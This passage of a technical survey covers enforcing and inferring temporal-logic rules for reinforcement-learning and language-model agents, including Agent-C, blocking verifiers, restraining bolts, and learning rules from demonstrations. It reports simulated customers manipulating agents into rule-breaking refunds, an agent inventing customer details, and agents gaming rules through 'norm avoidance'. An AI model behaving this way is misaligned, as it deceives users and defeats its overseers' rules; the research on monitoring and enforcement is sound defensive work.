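$$\min_{u,\,\epsilon\ge 0}\;\lVert u\rVert^2+K\epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot b+kb\ge-\epsilon,\qquad \lVert u_{\text{RL}}+u\rVert\le u_{\max}$$

ḃ is the rate at which the margin changes. With k = 0.1, a margin of 10 seconds may shrink by up to 1 second per second, but a margin of 1 second may shrink by only 0.1 seconds per second. The agent can therefore pursue reward freely while it has plenty of time, and is gradually restricted as the margin shrinks. The slack ε relaxes the rule when the robot cannot move fast enough, and the large weight K keeps ε small.

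The theorem guarantees that b never falls below −ε/k, so the robot is late by at most ε/k time steps. This guarantee is weaker than satisfying the formula, and the theorem does not limit ε in advance.

In both experiments, each run lasted 300 steps, and the agent earned reward for reaching and monitoring a goal region. The first formula required the agent to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps. The second required it to reach one randomly moving target within 60 steps and another between steps 150 and 180, to stay with each for 10 steps, and to visit a moving charger every 110 steps. Over all of training, including the early runs when the policy was still poor, the agents satisfied the first formula 99.56% of the time and the second 95.2%. Yüksel and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to late arrivals.

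Over ten training runs per condition, the agent without a formula earned the most reward on average, and the agent with the second formula earned the least. Some loss is unavoidable because the robot has to leave the goal region. The worst-case margin probably adds to it. If the charger in the example above were parked, the robot would need only 20 seconds to reach it, but the method would still send it there with 40 seconds left. The experiments do not show how much of the loss was necessary, because they did not include another constrained method for comparison.

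Yüksel and colleagues call their method model-free because the learner has no model of the reward or the dynamics, but the correction step does rely on a model of how the robot moves. They leave to future work robots with more complicated motion, such as those that must turn before they can drive.

### Ordering rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Many rules for such agents concern the order of calls. Checking these rules requires only a record of past calls and some facts from a database, not a model of what the customer will do next. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each call before the agent makes it.

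In Agent-C, a developer writes rules with operators such as Before and After. For example, one rule requires the agent to have successfully looked up the customer who owns an order before retrieving that order. Agent-C translates the rules and the calls so far into logic, adds the proposed call, and uses an automatic solver to check whether the sequence can still be completed without a violation. If it can't, the language model has to generate a different call. Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of the call if the model is open, but has to prompt a closed model again.

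Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the record compliant in this sense. This guarantee fully enforces Before rules. Under an After rule, such as one requiring the agent to close every file it opens, the record stays compliant as long as the agent could still close the file later. If the agent stops without closing it, Agent-C can only end the session with an error.

Agent-C's evaluation used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks (115 for retail and 50 for an airline). The language models were already trained, so completing the customer's task takes the place of maximising a reward. The baselines were an unrestricted agent, a rule-based monitor called AgentSpec, and DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each call. Conformance is the percentage of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and utility is the percentage it completed without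 breaking any.

| Model | Method | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | unrestricted | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
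| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | unrestricted | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5 | unrestricted | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |

Agent-C raised utility over the unrestricted agent for all five models tested, in both domains. AgentSpec was the only baseline to beat it, and only on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. In 17 further retail scenarios, a simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the rules, for instance by sending a refund to a different account. Unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in five of these scenarios, while no agent using Agent-C did so in any. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C took 44% longer per task than the unrestricted agent.

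Utility counts only tasks completed without breaking a rule, so the gains in utility do not show that enforcement helped the agents complete more tasks overall. The unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7% of retail tasks, and Agent-C raised its utility by 3.9 percentage points. The whole gain could come from tasks that the agent had previously completed by breaking a rule and now completed properly.

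### Whether blocked agents recover

*The Verifier Tax*, by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), reports much worse results for blocking on the same benchmark. The checker was the same small language model as the agent, with 9 or 20 billion parameters. It caught up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks compliantly. Checking and revising also roughly doubled or tripled the number of tokens the agents used.

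Sah and colleagues conclude that agents are bad at finding a compliant alternative after a block, but their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Agents completed 18.7% of tasks in which the checker blocked something and no tool call failed, against 21.3% of tasks with neither a block nor a failed call. A block alone therefore made little difference to completion, although the rate fell to 7.7% when both happened in the same task. With the larger model, about a fifth of retail tasks still ended in a completion that broke a rule, so the checker missed violations that mattered. The most common violation was inventing a customer's details. One agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode, and the benchmark accepted it. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) caution that the finding rests on this one study.

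He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, agree that blocking can leave an agent unable to continue, so they have it write a plan first. An automatic verifier checks the plan against the rules before the agent calls any tool. A monitor then blocks forbidden calls as usual, and the agent can use the plan to decide what to do instead. The plan also helps with "eventually" rules, such as one that requires the agent to read a file back after writing to it. Blocking single calls cannot make the agent do this, but the verifier can reject any plan that leaves the step out.

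They report all completions and compliant completions separately. These are the percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 on a newer version of the retail tasks and on Toolathlon, a set of longer computer tasks:

| Method | Retail, all | Retail, compliant | Toolathlon, all | Toolathlon, compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 53.5 | 46.5 | 30.2 | 11.6 |
| AgentSpec | 44.7 | 37.7 | 27.9 | 9.3 |
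| Soteria | 90.4 | 90.4 | 18.6 | 18.6 |

AgentSpec, which blocks calls without offering a plan, lowered both figures in both sets of tasks. Soteria greatly increased both figures in retail, but it cost $0.64 per task, compared with $0.37 without enforcement. On Toolathlon, Soteria cut the number of completed tasks by more than a third but raised the number completed within the rules by 60%. He and colleagues did not test Agent-C.

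## A formula imposed by another party: the restraining bolt

A shield works only if someone can block the agent's actions. An authority that did not build the agent may have to influence it through training alone, and may want to impose rules about things the agent cannot perceive. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method for this situation, named after the device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient.

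The main example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot knows its own position and the locations of the people, drinks and snacks, and it earns a reward for each delivery. The authority adds a rule that the robot must serve every person exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors. Checking this rule requires knowing each person's identity, age and past deliveries, but the robot can't sense identity or age and can't remember past deliveries. The restraining bolt therefore has its own sensors, which might include a face-recognition service.

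The authority writes the rule in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs, or in the more expressive LDLf, and translates it into an automaton. With two guests, 17 states are enough. Each guest has received nothing, a drink, a snack or both, which makes 16 combinations, and the last state records a violation.

After every step, the bolt sends the robot the current automaton state q and an extra reward if that state is accepting. With one automaton and one reward rᵢ for each rule i, the robot's total reward for a step is

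$$R'(q,s,a,q',s')=R(s,a,s')+\sum_{i:\;q'_i\ \text{accepting}} r_i$$

Here s stands for the robot's own features. This is a weighted formulation in which the authority's reward serves as λ. The authority can also have the bolt give its reward only at the end of a run.

The robot receives only a state and never learns anyone's age. It learns by trial and error that taking beer to a certain table leads to a state from which it never gets the extra reward. The authority doesn't need a model of the world or knowledge of how the robot works inside.

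### What the reduction theorem assumes

The main theorem reduces this two-party problem to ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent can learn an optimal policy by treating each pair (q, s) as a state of an MDP, and it does not need the authority's features, written ℓ, to do so.

To prove this, De Giacomo and colleagues must show that the value of a pair (q, s) does not depend on ℓ. They observe that the next automaton state depends only on q and the next features ℓ′, and then delete ℓ from the transition probabilities. That step does not follow, because ℓ can affect which ℓ′ comes next.

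Suppose an adult and a minor sit down in two seats at random, and the robot has one beer and one juice. The minor always wears a red coat, and at the door the robot can see whether the guest in the red coat turns left or right. At the bar, the coat is out of view. A robot that remembers the turn can serve both guests correctly every time. If it uses only its current features and the automaton state, which are the same for both seating arrangements, it serves the right drinks only half the time.

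The theorem therefore needs an extra condition:

$$P(q',s'\mid q,s,\ell,a)=P(q',s'\mid q,s,a)$$

In words, once we know the automaton state and the agent's own features, the authority's features must not help predict what comes next. The party experiment meets this condition if each seat always has the same guest, since the robot's position then reveals whom it is serving. The video game Breakout, another test domain, violates the condition because the agent's features describe the paddle and the ball but not the bricks, which determine where the ball bounces. The agent learned the task anyway, so the method can work where the theorem does not apply.

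### The test domains

De Giacomo and colleagues trained agents in simulation with Sarsa, a standard algorithm similar to Q-learning. In Sapientino, which is based on an educational game, a robot moves on a 5 × 7 grid and beeps on coloured cells.

| Task | Rule | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, agent can move and fire | clear the columns of bricks from left to right | 5 minutes |
| Breakout, agent can only move | the same | 1 hour |
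| Sapientino, robot moves in four directions | visit two cells of each of seven colours, in a fixed colour order | 3 minutes |
| Sapientino, robot has to turn | visit all three cells of each colour, in a fixed colour order | 1 hour |
| Party with two guests | one drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes |

The agents learned to follow the rule in every task, and the party robot did so after about one minute. The researchers had chosen time limits long enough for this, and they sped up learning by giving part of the bolt's reward early, as the automaton progressed. The results are therefore better evidence that agents and bolts are interchangeable than that agents will learn to follow a rule. The same Breakout bolt worked on two agents with different abilities, and the Sapientino agent also learned ten tasks in a world modelled on the game Minecraft.

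The method does not guarantee that an agent obeys the rule during or after training. To check a finished policy, the authority would have to model how the agent's actions affect ℓ, which the bolt was meant to make unnecessary.

In *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020), the same four researchers removed the need to write the formula. An expert agent can perform a task but cannot describe it. The expert labels its own runs as good or bad, the bolt's sensors record the same runs using the authority's features, and the L* algorithm builds an automaton that accepts the good runs and rejects the bad ones. A bolt with this automaton then trains a second agent. In Breakout, the expert cleared the columns by shooting, and the learner cleared them by bouncing the ball.

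The learners succeeded in all three domains tested, but the labels were unusually reliable. The researchers used a known formula to label the runs, according to the experiments' project page, WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*. Even when the automaton is learned, someone must still choose the size of the reward.

### When the reward is too small

De Giacomo and colleagues say the authority needs to know only the order of magnitude of the agent's rewards to scale its own. In a footnote, they call finding the right scale important but outside the scope of the paper.

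Suppose the party robot receives a reward of 1 per delivery and has time for 20 deliveries in an evening. With two guests, the rule allows only four. The bolt adds a reward of r at the end of the evening if the robot has followed the rule. Ignoring discounting, the robot receives 4 + r if it follows the rule and 20 if it doesn't, so r must exceed 16 to make following the rule the better choice. If r = 10, the robot gets 6 more by making all 20 deliveries and forgoing the bolt's reward.

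The authority needs to know how much the agent could gain over a whole run by breaking the rule, so knowing the order of magnitude of the rewards is not enough. If the party lasts ten times as long, the robot still earns 1 per delivery, but r has to exceed 196. The robot's owner can also change the possible gain by rescaling the rewards.

A reward large enough to prevent open disobedience may still be too small to prevent carelessness. Suppose the robot can take a short cut that earns it an extra 0.5 but gives it a 2% chance of mixing up two drinks. With r = 17, the robot loses an average of 0.34 from mix-ups, which is less than it gains, so it takes the short cut. Only an r above 0.5/0.02 = 25 prevents this. The bound on λ from Shah and colleagues would give a safe value, but an outside authority is unlikely to know the quantities needed to calculate it.

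The experiments hardly test this problem. In Breakout, each brick earns the same reward in any order, and in Sapientino the agent has no task of its own beyond moving around the grid. In the party task, each run ends as soon as the robot makes the rule impossible to satisfy, so the robot cannot then collect rewards by disobeying. An authority that can end the run has a much stronger means of control than a bonus.

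### Penalties instead of bonuses

A large reward can also backfire. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives the example of a merchant who gathers resources and sells them at a market. Gathering a resource earns a reward of 50, and selling one earns 100. The rule forbids cutting wood, and the bolt gives a reward of r at every step while the rule holds. The merchant can obey the rule, cut the wood, or waste 15 steps among bandits, collecting r at each step.

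With γ = 0.9, they calculate that r must exceed 103.1 to make obedience better than cutting wood but stay below 60.0 to make it better than stalling, so no value of r does both.

This calculation overstates the problem because it deducts r only at the step where the merchant cuts the wood. In the original bolt, a violated "always" formula stays violated, so the merchant would also lose r at every later step. The minimum r then falls to about 22, and any value from there up to 60 works. If the bolt applies r only at the end of the run, stalling brings no benefit, and any large enough r works. Stalling is still a risk when the bolt applies r at every step, and Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles in their experiments.

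The normative restraining bolt solves this problem by penalising violations instead of rewarding compliance. Its automaton detects a violation, such as F(at_tree & cut), and usually resets afterwards. In the merchant example, a penalty above 103.1 prevents woodcutting. The penalty has no upper limit because the merchant no longer earns anything by stalling.

Separate penalties also allow rules about what to do after breaking another rule. In one case study, the merchant must avoid dangerous areas, but must hand over its goods if bandits attack it there. A single formula that requires both is violated as soon as the merchant enters the area, so the second rule has no further effect. With penalties of 5 for entering and 120 for refusing to hand over the goods, the merchant avoided one dangerous area and followed the second rule in another that it had to pass through. Neufeld and colleagues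 found these penalties by trial and error.

### Calculating the penalties from a ranking

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, which the same researchers published in 2025, replaces trial and error with a calculation. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning.) The authority ranks its rules, and the agent's own reward comes last. The algorithm first computes every policy that is optimal for some set of positive penalties. It then identifies the policy π* that is best under the ranking and solves a linear program for the smallest penalties that make it win:

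$$\min_{r_1,\dots,r_N>0}\;\sum_i r_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\pi^*)-\sum_i r_iC_i(\pi^*)\;\ge\; V(\pi)-\sum_i r_iC_i(\pi)+\epsilon\quad\text{for every other }\pi$$

V is the agent's own return, Cᵢ is the expected discounted number of violations of rule i, and ε is a small positive margin. For the two rules about dangerous areas, the program gave penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the values chosen by hand.

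In another case, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid danger. The computed penalties were 15.5 for being late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important rule had the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant already earns a reward for selling at the market. The size of a penalty therefore depends on how much extra incentive the agent needs, not on how important the rule is.

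Neufeld and colleagues prove that any optimal policy under these penalties follows the ranking. The guarantee applies to discounted violations, so late violations count for little. The agent also learns a separate value estimate for each rule, so the authority can suspend a rule without retraining the agent. In one test, an exception to the ban on woodcutting took effect after 15 steps, and the merchant left the first tree alone and cut the second.

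The calculation removes much of the original separation between the two parties. It uses a form of value iteration, which requires the transition probabilities and the agent's reward function, but De Giacomo and colleagues designed the bolt for an authority that has neither. Even in a small grid world, finding the two penalties for the sunset case took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

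### Searching for penalties in deep reinforcement learning

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, apply normative bolts to neural networks that play the video game Pac-Man. They search for penalties by training agents with many different values and scoring the results. They also drop the strict ranking, since a self-driving car that put avoiding collisions above everything else would never leave the garage. The score for a set of penalties is

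$$\frac{\text{average return}}{\text{highest possible return}}+\sum_i b^{\,w(i)}\times(\text{compliance with rule } i)$$

Here w(i) is larger for more important rules, and compliance is 1 when the agent never breaks the rule. A large b approaches a strict ranking, while b = 1 gives every term equal weight. They used b = 10, so the designer still chooses how to trade the terms off against each other, but the trade-off now applies to percentages instead of the agent's raw rewards.

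Under a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts, agents trained with PPO ate about one ghost in 200 games, compared with 3.6 per game without the rule. Their average score fell from 1,498 to 839. Each ghost is worth 200 points, so the ghosts they no longer ate account for the entire loss.

A second rule, "hungry", conflicted with the first by requiring Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. With "hungry" ranked higher, the PPO agents violated it in about 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the minimum of one. As in FlatWorld, a suitable weight did not guarantee successful learning. Agents trained with a deep Q-network, a neural version of Q-learning, violated "hungry" in 41% of games and won only 18%.

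Each search tried 100 sets of penalties and trained five agents per set. Training an agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours, so one search takes roughly 2,500 hours of processor time. The authority also has to retrain the agent hundreds of times and measure its score, which is unrealistic if the agent belongs to someone else.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) keeps separate value estimates for reward and violations and ranks them instead of adding them, so it doesn't need an exchange rate between the two. This method requires access to how the agent chooses its actions, whereas the original bolt treats the agent as a black box.

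Alcaraz also identifies a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the rules instead of complying with them as their designer intended. No penalty for violations can solve this problem. In one of the 2024 case studies, the merchant may cut wood only if it is carrying none. A merchant that dumps its wood before each tree can cut down any number of trees without breaking this rule. Only the merchant's own reward function deters this, because it happens to penalise dumping goods away from the market.

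## Inferring the formula from demonstrations before optimising reward

Even a carefully written rule can miss what its author wanted, as when the merchant dumps its wood before each tree. In the two-stage approach, an algorithm first infers the formula from recorded examples of good behaviour. The designer then fixes that formula and optimises reward or plans under it, using any method that works for handwritten specifications. People can read the formula before an agent acts on it, and they can reuse it with a different reward or in a different building.

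Good behaviour alone does not determine a formula. Every run satisfies the empty requirement "true", so a learner that only has to fit the good runs could return that. Examples of bad behaviour help rule out such formulas. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, describe a robot that empties office bins into a container. A good run visits the office before the container and a bad run visits them in the opposite order, which suggests the formula F(office & FX container). Two more bad runs pass through a wet area, and adding G ¬wet excludes them. Finding the smallest formula that separates good runs from bad ones is NP-hard even for very small fragments of LTL. Their algorithm therefore returns a formula that may be longer than necessary, and usually improves on it if given more time.

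In robotics, bad examples can be dangerous to collect, because someone would have to drop fragile objects or crash into obstacles. Many methods therefore learn from good runs only.

### A habit that looks like a rule

Suppose a person shows a robot how to deliver post. The left corridor from the lobby to the mail room is 20 metres long and the right corridor is 30. In all ten demonstrations the person turns left, because that way is shorter. These runs fit the formula F mailroom, but they also fit F mailroom & G ¬right, which forbids the right corridor.

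A learner that ignores distance may infer the second formula because nobody turned right in the demonstrations. Suppose the left corridor in a new building is 60 metres long and the right one is 25. A robot that ranks the inferred formula above its reward, or uses a shield built from that formula, will then travel 35 extra metres on every trip, even though nobody intended the formula as a rule.

The learner can also make the opposite mistake. If the right corridor led past a hospital ward where robots are forbidden, the person would have made the same ten trips. A learner that attributes every left turn to distance would omit the rule, and the robot would drive past the ward in the new building.

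More recordings from the first building cannot settle the matter. Let c(ξ) be the cost of a run ξ, and suppose the person always takes the cheapest run that obeys the rules. If φ is the true formula and ψ is a weaker one, a demonstration can rule out ψ only where obeying φ costs more:

$$\min_{\xi\models\varphi} c(\xi)\;>\;\min_{\xi\models\psi} c(\xi)$$

Both minimums are 20 metres in the first building but 60 and 25 metres in the new one, so a single trip there would show whether the person is following a rule or saving steps.

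### A probability for every formula

Ankit Shah, Pritish Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, assign a probability to each candidate formula. (This is a different Shah from the author of the CyclER paper.) They start from a prior P(φ) and update it with the demonstrations α₁, …, αₙ:

$$P(\varphi\mid\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n)\;\propto\;P(\varphi)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\alpha_i\mid\varphi)$$

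Each formula joins clauses of three kinds with "and":

| Kind | Form | Example from setting a table |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G τ | The person's wrists never come too close to the centrepiece. |
| Eventually | π_w → F ω_w | If the table needs a bowl, the bowl ends up in its place. |
| Order | π_w → (¬ω_v U ω_w) | If the table needs a dinner plate, the bowl is not in place until the dinner plate is. |

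The designer supplies the propositions and the candidate clauses. The prior includes each "always" and "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. It has three versions, which differ in how they generate the order clauses. Prior 1 puts all the steps into one random sequence. Prior 2 shuffles the steps and cuts the sequence after each one with probability 0.3, leaving separate chains with no order between them. Prior 3 arranges the steps in trees, where each step must come before everything on its branches.

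The likelihood is higher when a run satisfies a stricter formula. A formula with N clauses has 2^N combinations of true and false clauses, and only one makes the formula true. Ankit Shah and colleagues treat all combinations as equally likely, so they give a run that satisfies the formula a likelihood proportional to 2^N. A run that violates it gets a fixed penalty value. When they tried a likelihood that ignored the number of clauses, the inference favoured simple formulas that captured little of the task.

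Each extra clause therefore doubles a formula's likelihood for every run that satisfies it. In the post example, ten left turns multiply the odds in favour of G ¬right by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The prior odds are 4 to 1 (0.8 against 0.2), so the odds that the habit is a rule are 4,096 to 1, without taking distance into account.

In a simulated test, an agent visited five points, three of them in a fixed order, while avoiding threats. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable. The researchers then recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a table with up to eight pieces. Where the dinner plate, small plate and bowl formed a stack, people had to place them in that order. With prior 2, the method identified the true formula in all cases.

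With prior 3, it added order constraints that were not part of the task. The most probable formula from all 71 demonstrations required placing the fork before the spoon, and 67 of the runs satisfied this. Those 67 runs multiply the likelihood of the extra clause by more than 10²⁰, which evidently outweighed the four exceptions. A run whose table needs no fork also counts in favour of the clause, because it satisfies the clause automatically.

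Ankit Shah and colleagues report a similarity of over 90% between the inferred and true formulas, measured as the number of clauses they share divided by the number of distinct clauses across both. The true table formula has 12 clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the order of the stack. Adding the fork clause lowers the similarity only to 12/13, or 92%, so a formula can score highly and still contain a rule that nobody intended. Shah and colleagues consider extra order constraints harmless because these do not lead to incorrect behaviour, but a robot that ranks satisfying such a formula above speed will delay placing the spoon whenever the fork arrives late.

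Other methods replace the count of clauses with a model of behaviour. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) compares how often the demonstrations satisfy the formula with how often random actions would in the same environment, so rules that are hard to break get little credit. This does not solve the post problem, because an agent acting at random does not prefer the shorter corridor. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) looks for the specification that best predicts the behaviour of a teacher who is trying to satisfy it. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, extend the search to automata. Their algorithm can use existing planners and automaton learners without access to their inner workings, but they tested it with only a few predefined propositions, and they say wider use needs faster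 planners.

### Inferring the formula with the help of the cost

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, assume that demonstrators try to keep some cost low, such as the length of their path. A formula explains the demonstrations if it meets three conditions:

- **Feasibility.** Every demonstration satisfies the formula.
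- **Local optimality.** No small change to a demonstrated path lowers its cost while keeping the same pattern of regions entered and avoided. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are standard equations for a constrained minimum, express this. They help to locate the regions, because a path that bends for no other reason is probably touching the edge of one.
- **Near-optimality overall.** No run that satisfies the formula costs less than c(ξ_dem)/(1 + δ), where ξ_dem is the demonstration and δ is the inefficiency that the designer allows for.

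It is hard to impose the last condition directly, so the algorithm works by trial and error:

1. Propose a formula of a given size that meets the first two conditions.
2. Search for a counterexample, which is a run that satisfies the formula and costs less than the limit.
3. If there is one, an efficient demonstrator free to act that way would have done so. Add it to a list of bad runs that later formulas must exclude, and return to step 1.
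4. If no formula of this size is left, allow a larger one.

Counterexamples thus take the place of the bad runs that a teacher could not safely provide. In the post example, the shortest run that satisfies F mailroom is 20 metres, the same length as the demonstrations, so there is no counterexample. The algorithm therefore keeps the shorter formula and does not forbid the right corridor. If the person had walked 60 metres along the left corridor in the new building, the 25-metre route would have been a counterexample for any δ below 1.4, and the algorithm would have had to find a stricter formula.

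The later journal version, *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, proves that the algorithm returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. The proof assumes that the demonstrations are locally optimal, that the algorithm can express the true formula, and that the search never misses a counterexample. The planner used in most of the experiments could miss one, so the guarantee does not fully cover those experiments.

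A formula can be consistent with the demonstrations and still be wrong. In one test, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. In one building, this order was also the most efficient, and the algorithm did not learn that the coffee machine had to come before the goal. In a second building, the demonstrator doubled back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. With both demonstrations, the algorithm recovered the full formula.

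The first of the method's two stages already depends on a cost function. If that function measures distance but people are really avoiding a noisy corridor, the learner will look for a rule to explain the detour. Chou and colleagues' method can also estimate unknown weights in the cost function, but then the general algorithm may never finish.

The choice of δ has a similar effect. If δ is too small, the learner treats inefficiency in the demonstrations as evidence of a rule. If it is too large, the search finds no counterexample to a formula that omits a real rule whose effect on efficiency is small. Repeated demonstrations can help to set δ. From 25 inefficient runs of one simple task, Chou and colleagues estimated it as 0.008, just above the true value of 0.007.

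### Results on two arms and a quadrotor

| Robot | Task | Demonstrations | Given in advance | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm with seven joints | press a tap button, grasp a cup, deliver it upright | 2 | cost and approximate regions | three rounds of 30 minutes |
| Simulated quadrotor | visit three regions, avoid a building | 4 | form of the cost, but not its weights | 44 minutes |
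| Real arm with seven joints | box a can of soup, deliver it upright, then deliver crackers | 1, in virtual reality | cost and regions | 5 minutes |

The algorithm recovered the structure of the true formula in all three tasks. For the simulated arm, its first proposal allowed the robot to visit the button and the cup in either order and required the cup to be upright only from the moment the robot reached the customer. Counterexamples ruled out this formula and the next. Both demonstrations also passed through an irrelevant region, which the final formula correctly left out. One reason is that passing through it took no extra effort, so the demonstrations gave no evidence of a rule about it.

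The human demonstrations were far from efficient, so Chou and colleagues set δ = 0.7 for this arm, which meant that a counterexample's cost had to be less than 59% of the demonstration's. If a demonstration had been perfectly efficient, the search would have found no counterexample to a formula that left out a rule that raised the demonstration's cost by up to 70%.

With a single quadrotor demonstration, the algorithm misclassified the building as a region to visit and one of the regions as an obstacle. Two demonstrations were enough to correct both errors, and using all four recovered the exact cost weights.

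For the real arm, the algorithm rejected 13 formulas before finding the true one, although nine of the 15 propositions were irrelevant. The robot then carried out the task in a room with different furniture and object positions. However, the search had substantial help because, to save time, the researchers fixed how many copies of each operator a formula could use at the number in the true formula, plus one extra "eventually". This makes it less surprising that the inferred formula contained no irrelevant objects.

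### Treating frequency as preference

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) build an automaton directly, without inferring a formula first, in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*. Their algorithm groups similar situations and treats those that recur across demonstrations as sub-goals, such as "the red block is in its place". Each automaton state stands for the set of sub-goals completed so far. The probability of a transition is the share of demonstrations that took it, out of all those that reached the state it starts from. If seven people place the red block first and three place the yellow one first, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

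The robot follows the most probable transition it can carry out. In one test, nine demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks produced an automaton with six possible orders. When the yellow block was missing, the robot continued with another block. Baert and colleagues also used the method with a simulated drone and a simulated two-jointed arm. The method was much faster than the two they compared it with. One of those timed out on tasks with more than three sub-goals, and the other failed to infer correct formulas even for simple tasks.

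The automaton separates what people may do from what they usually do, as the post example requires. A designer could keep the permitted orders as the specification and let a separate reward choose among them. But this only works if the demonstrators' choices vary. All ten people turned left, so the left corridor becomes a required sub-goal and turning right has probability zero. If one of them had turned right, the automaton would record a preference of 0.9 for left. The automaton also cannot require a robot to avoid a place, and it cannot express an endless patrol because it counts each sub-goal at most once.

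Designers may still want to add requirements that the demonstrations do not cover. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) combines learned specifications with safety constraints to compute strategies that respond to the environment.

### Acting on an uncertain formula

Picking the most probable formula discards the uncertainty about the others. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019), a follow-up by Ankit Shah and others, instead keeps a belief, which is a set of formulas with their probabilities. It defines four criteria for satisfying a belief and turns each into a reward. It then builds an equivalent MDP, much as one would translate a formula into an automaton, so that any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve the problem. In an example from *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a robot setting a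 table gives one formula a probability of 0.3 and another 0.7. The behaviour that best fits this belief is to place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone.

The PUnS environment has no reward of its own, so the method does not address the conflict between reward and formula. A designer could add one by averaging the satisfaction probability over the candidate formulas:

$$\sum_i P(\varphi_i)\,\Pr(\pi\models\varphi_i)$$

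Suppose the post robot in the new building assigns probability 0.1 to the right corridor being forbidden. Turning right then has an average satisfaction probability of 0.9 and saves 35 metres. Under a weighted formulation, with λ measured in metres, the robot turns right if λ is below 350.

An average of 0.9 here reflects uncertainty about the rule, unlike the 0.9 of a robot that slips on one run in ten. If the corridor is forbidden, the robot breaks the rule on every trip. Averaging also cannot correct a bad belief. With odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of the rule, turning right has an average satisfaction probability of about 0.0002, so the robot would take the long way for almost any weight.

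Doubt about where a region lies is easier to handle. Chou and colleagues compute which points are inside a region under every estimate that fits the demonstrations, and which are outside it under every such estimate. A plan that relies only on those points satisfies the formula whichever estimate is correct. Their proof assumes that the formula's structure and the cost are known. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) addresses cases where the demonstrations themselves are uncertain.

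The learner can also ask questions that distinguish between candidate specifications, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026). In the post example, it could ask whether a trip along the right corridor would be acceptable, which the ten left turns could not settle. Without a person to ask, a learner could train a policy under its current formula and compare the result with the demonstrations, as in methods such as *ILCL* (2025) that alternate between inferring the formula and learning the policy.

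## Learning the formula and the policy together

An inferred formula can look right until an agent acts on it. If the formula omits a rule, an agent that maximises reward is likely to exploit the omission, because breaking the rule often brings more reward. Two methods therefore alternate between learning a formula and training a policy, so that each policy's violations help to correct the next formula. Inverse logic-constraint learning (Cho, Jang and Park, *ILCL*) compares the policy's runs with demonstrations. In *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024), a person labels the runs as safe or unsafe.

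### A game between formula and policy

ILCL starts with a known reward and a set of demonstrations, and treats learning as a game between two players. In round k, the constraint player looks for a formula φₖ that every demonstration satisfies and that the runs of earlier policies violate as often as possible. The policy player then solves

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr(\pi\models\varphi_k)=1$$

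This is the threshold formulation with c = 1.

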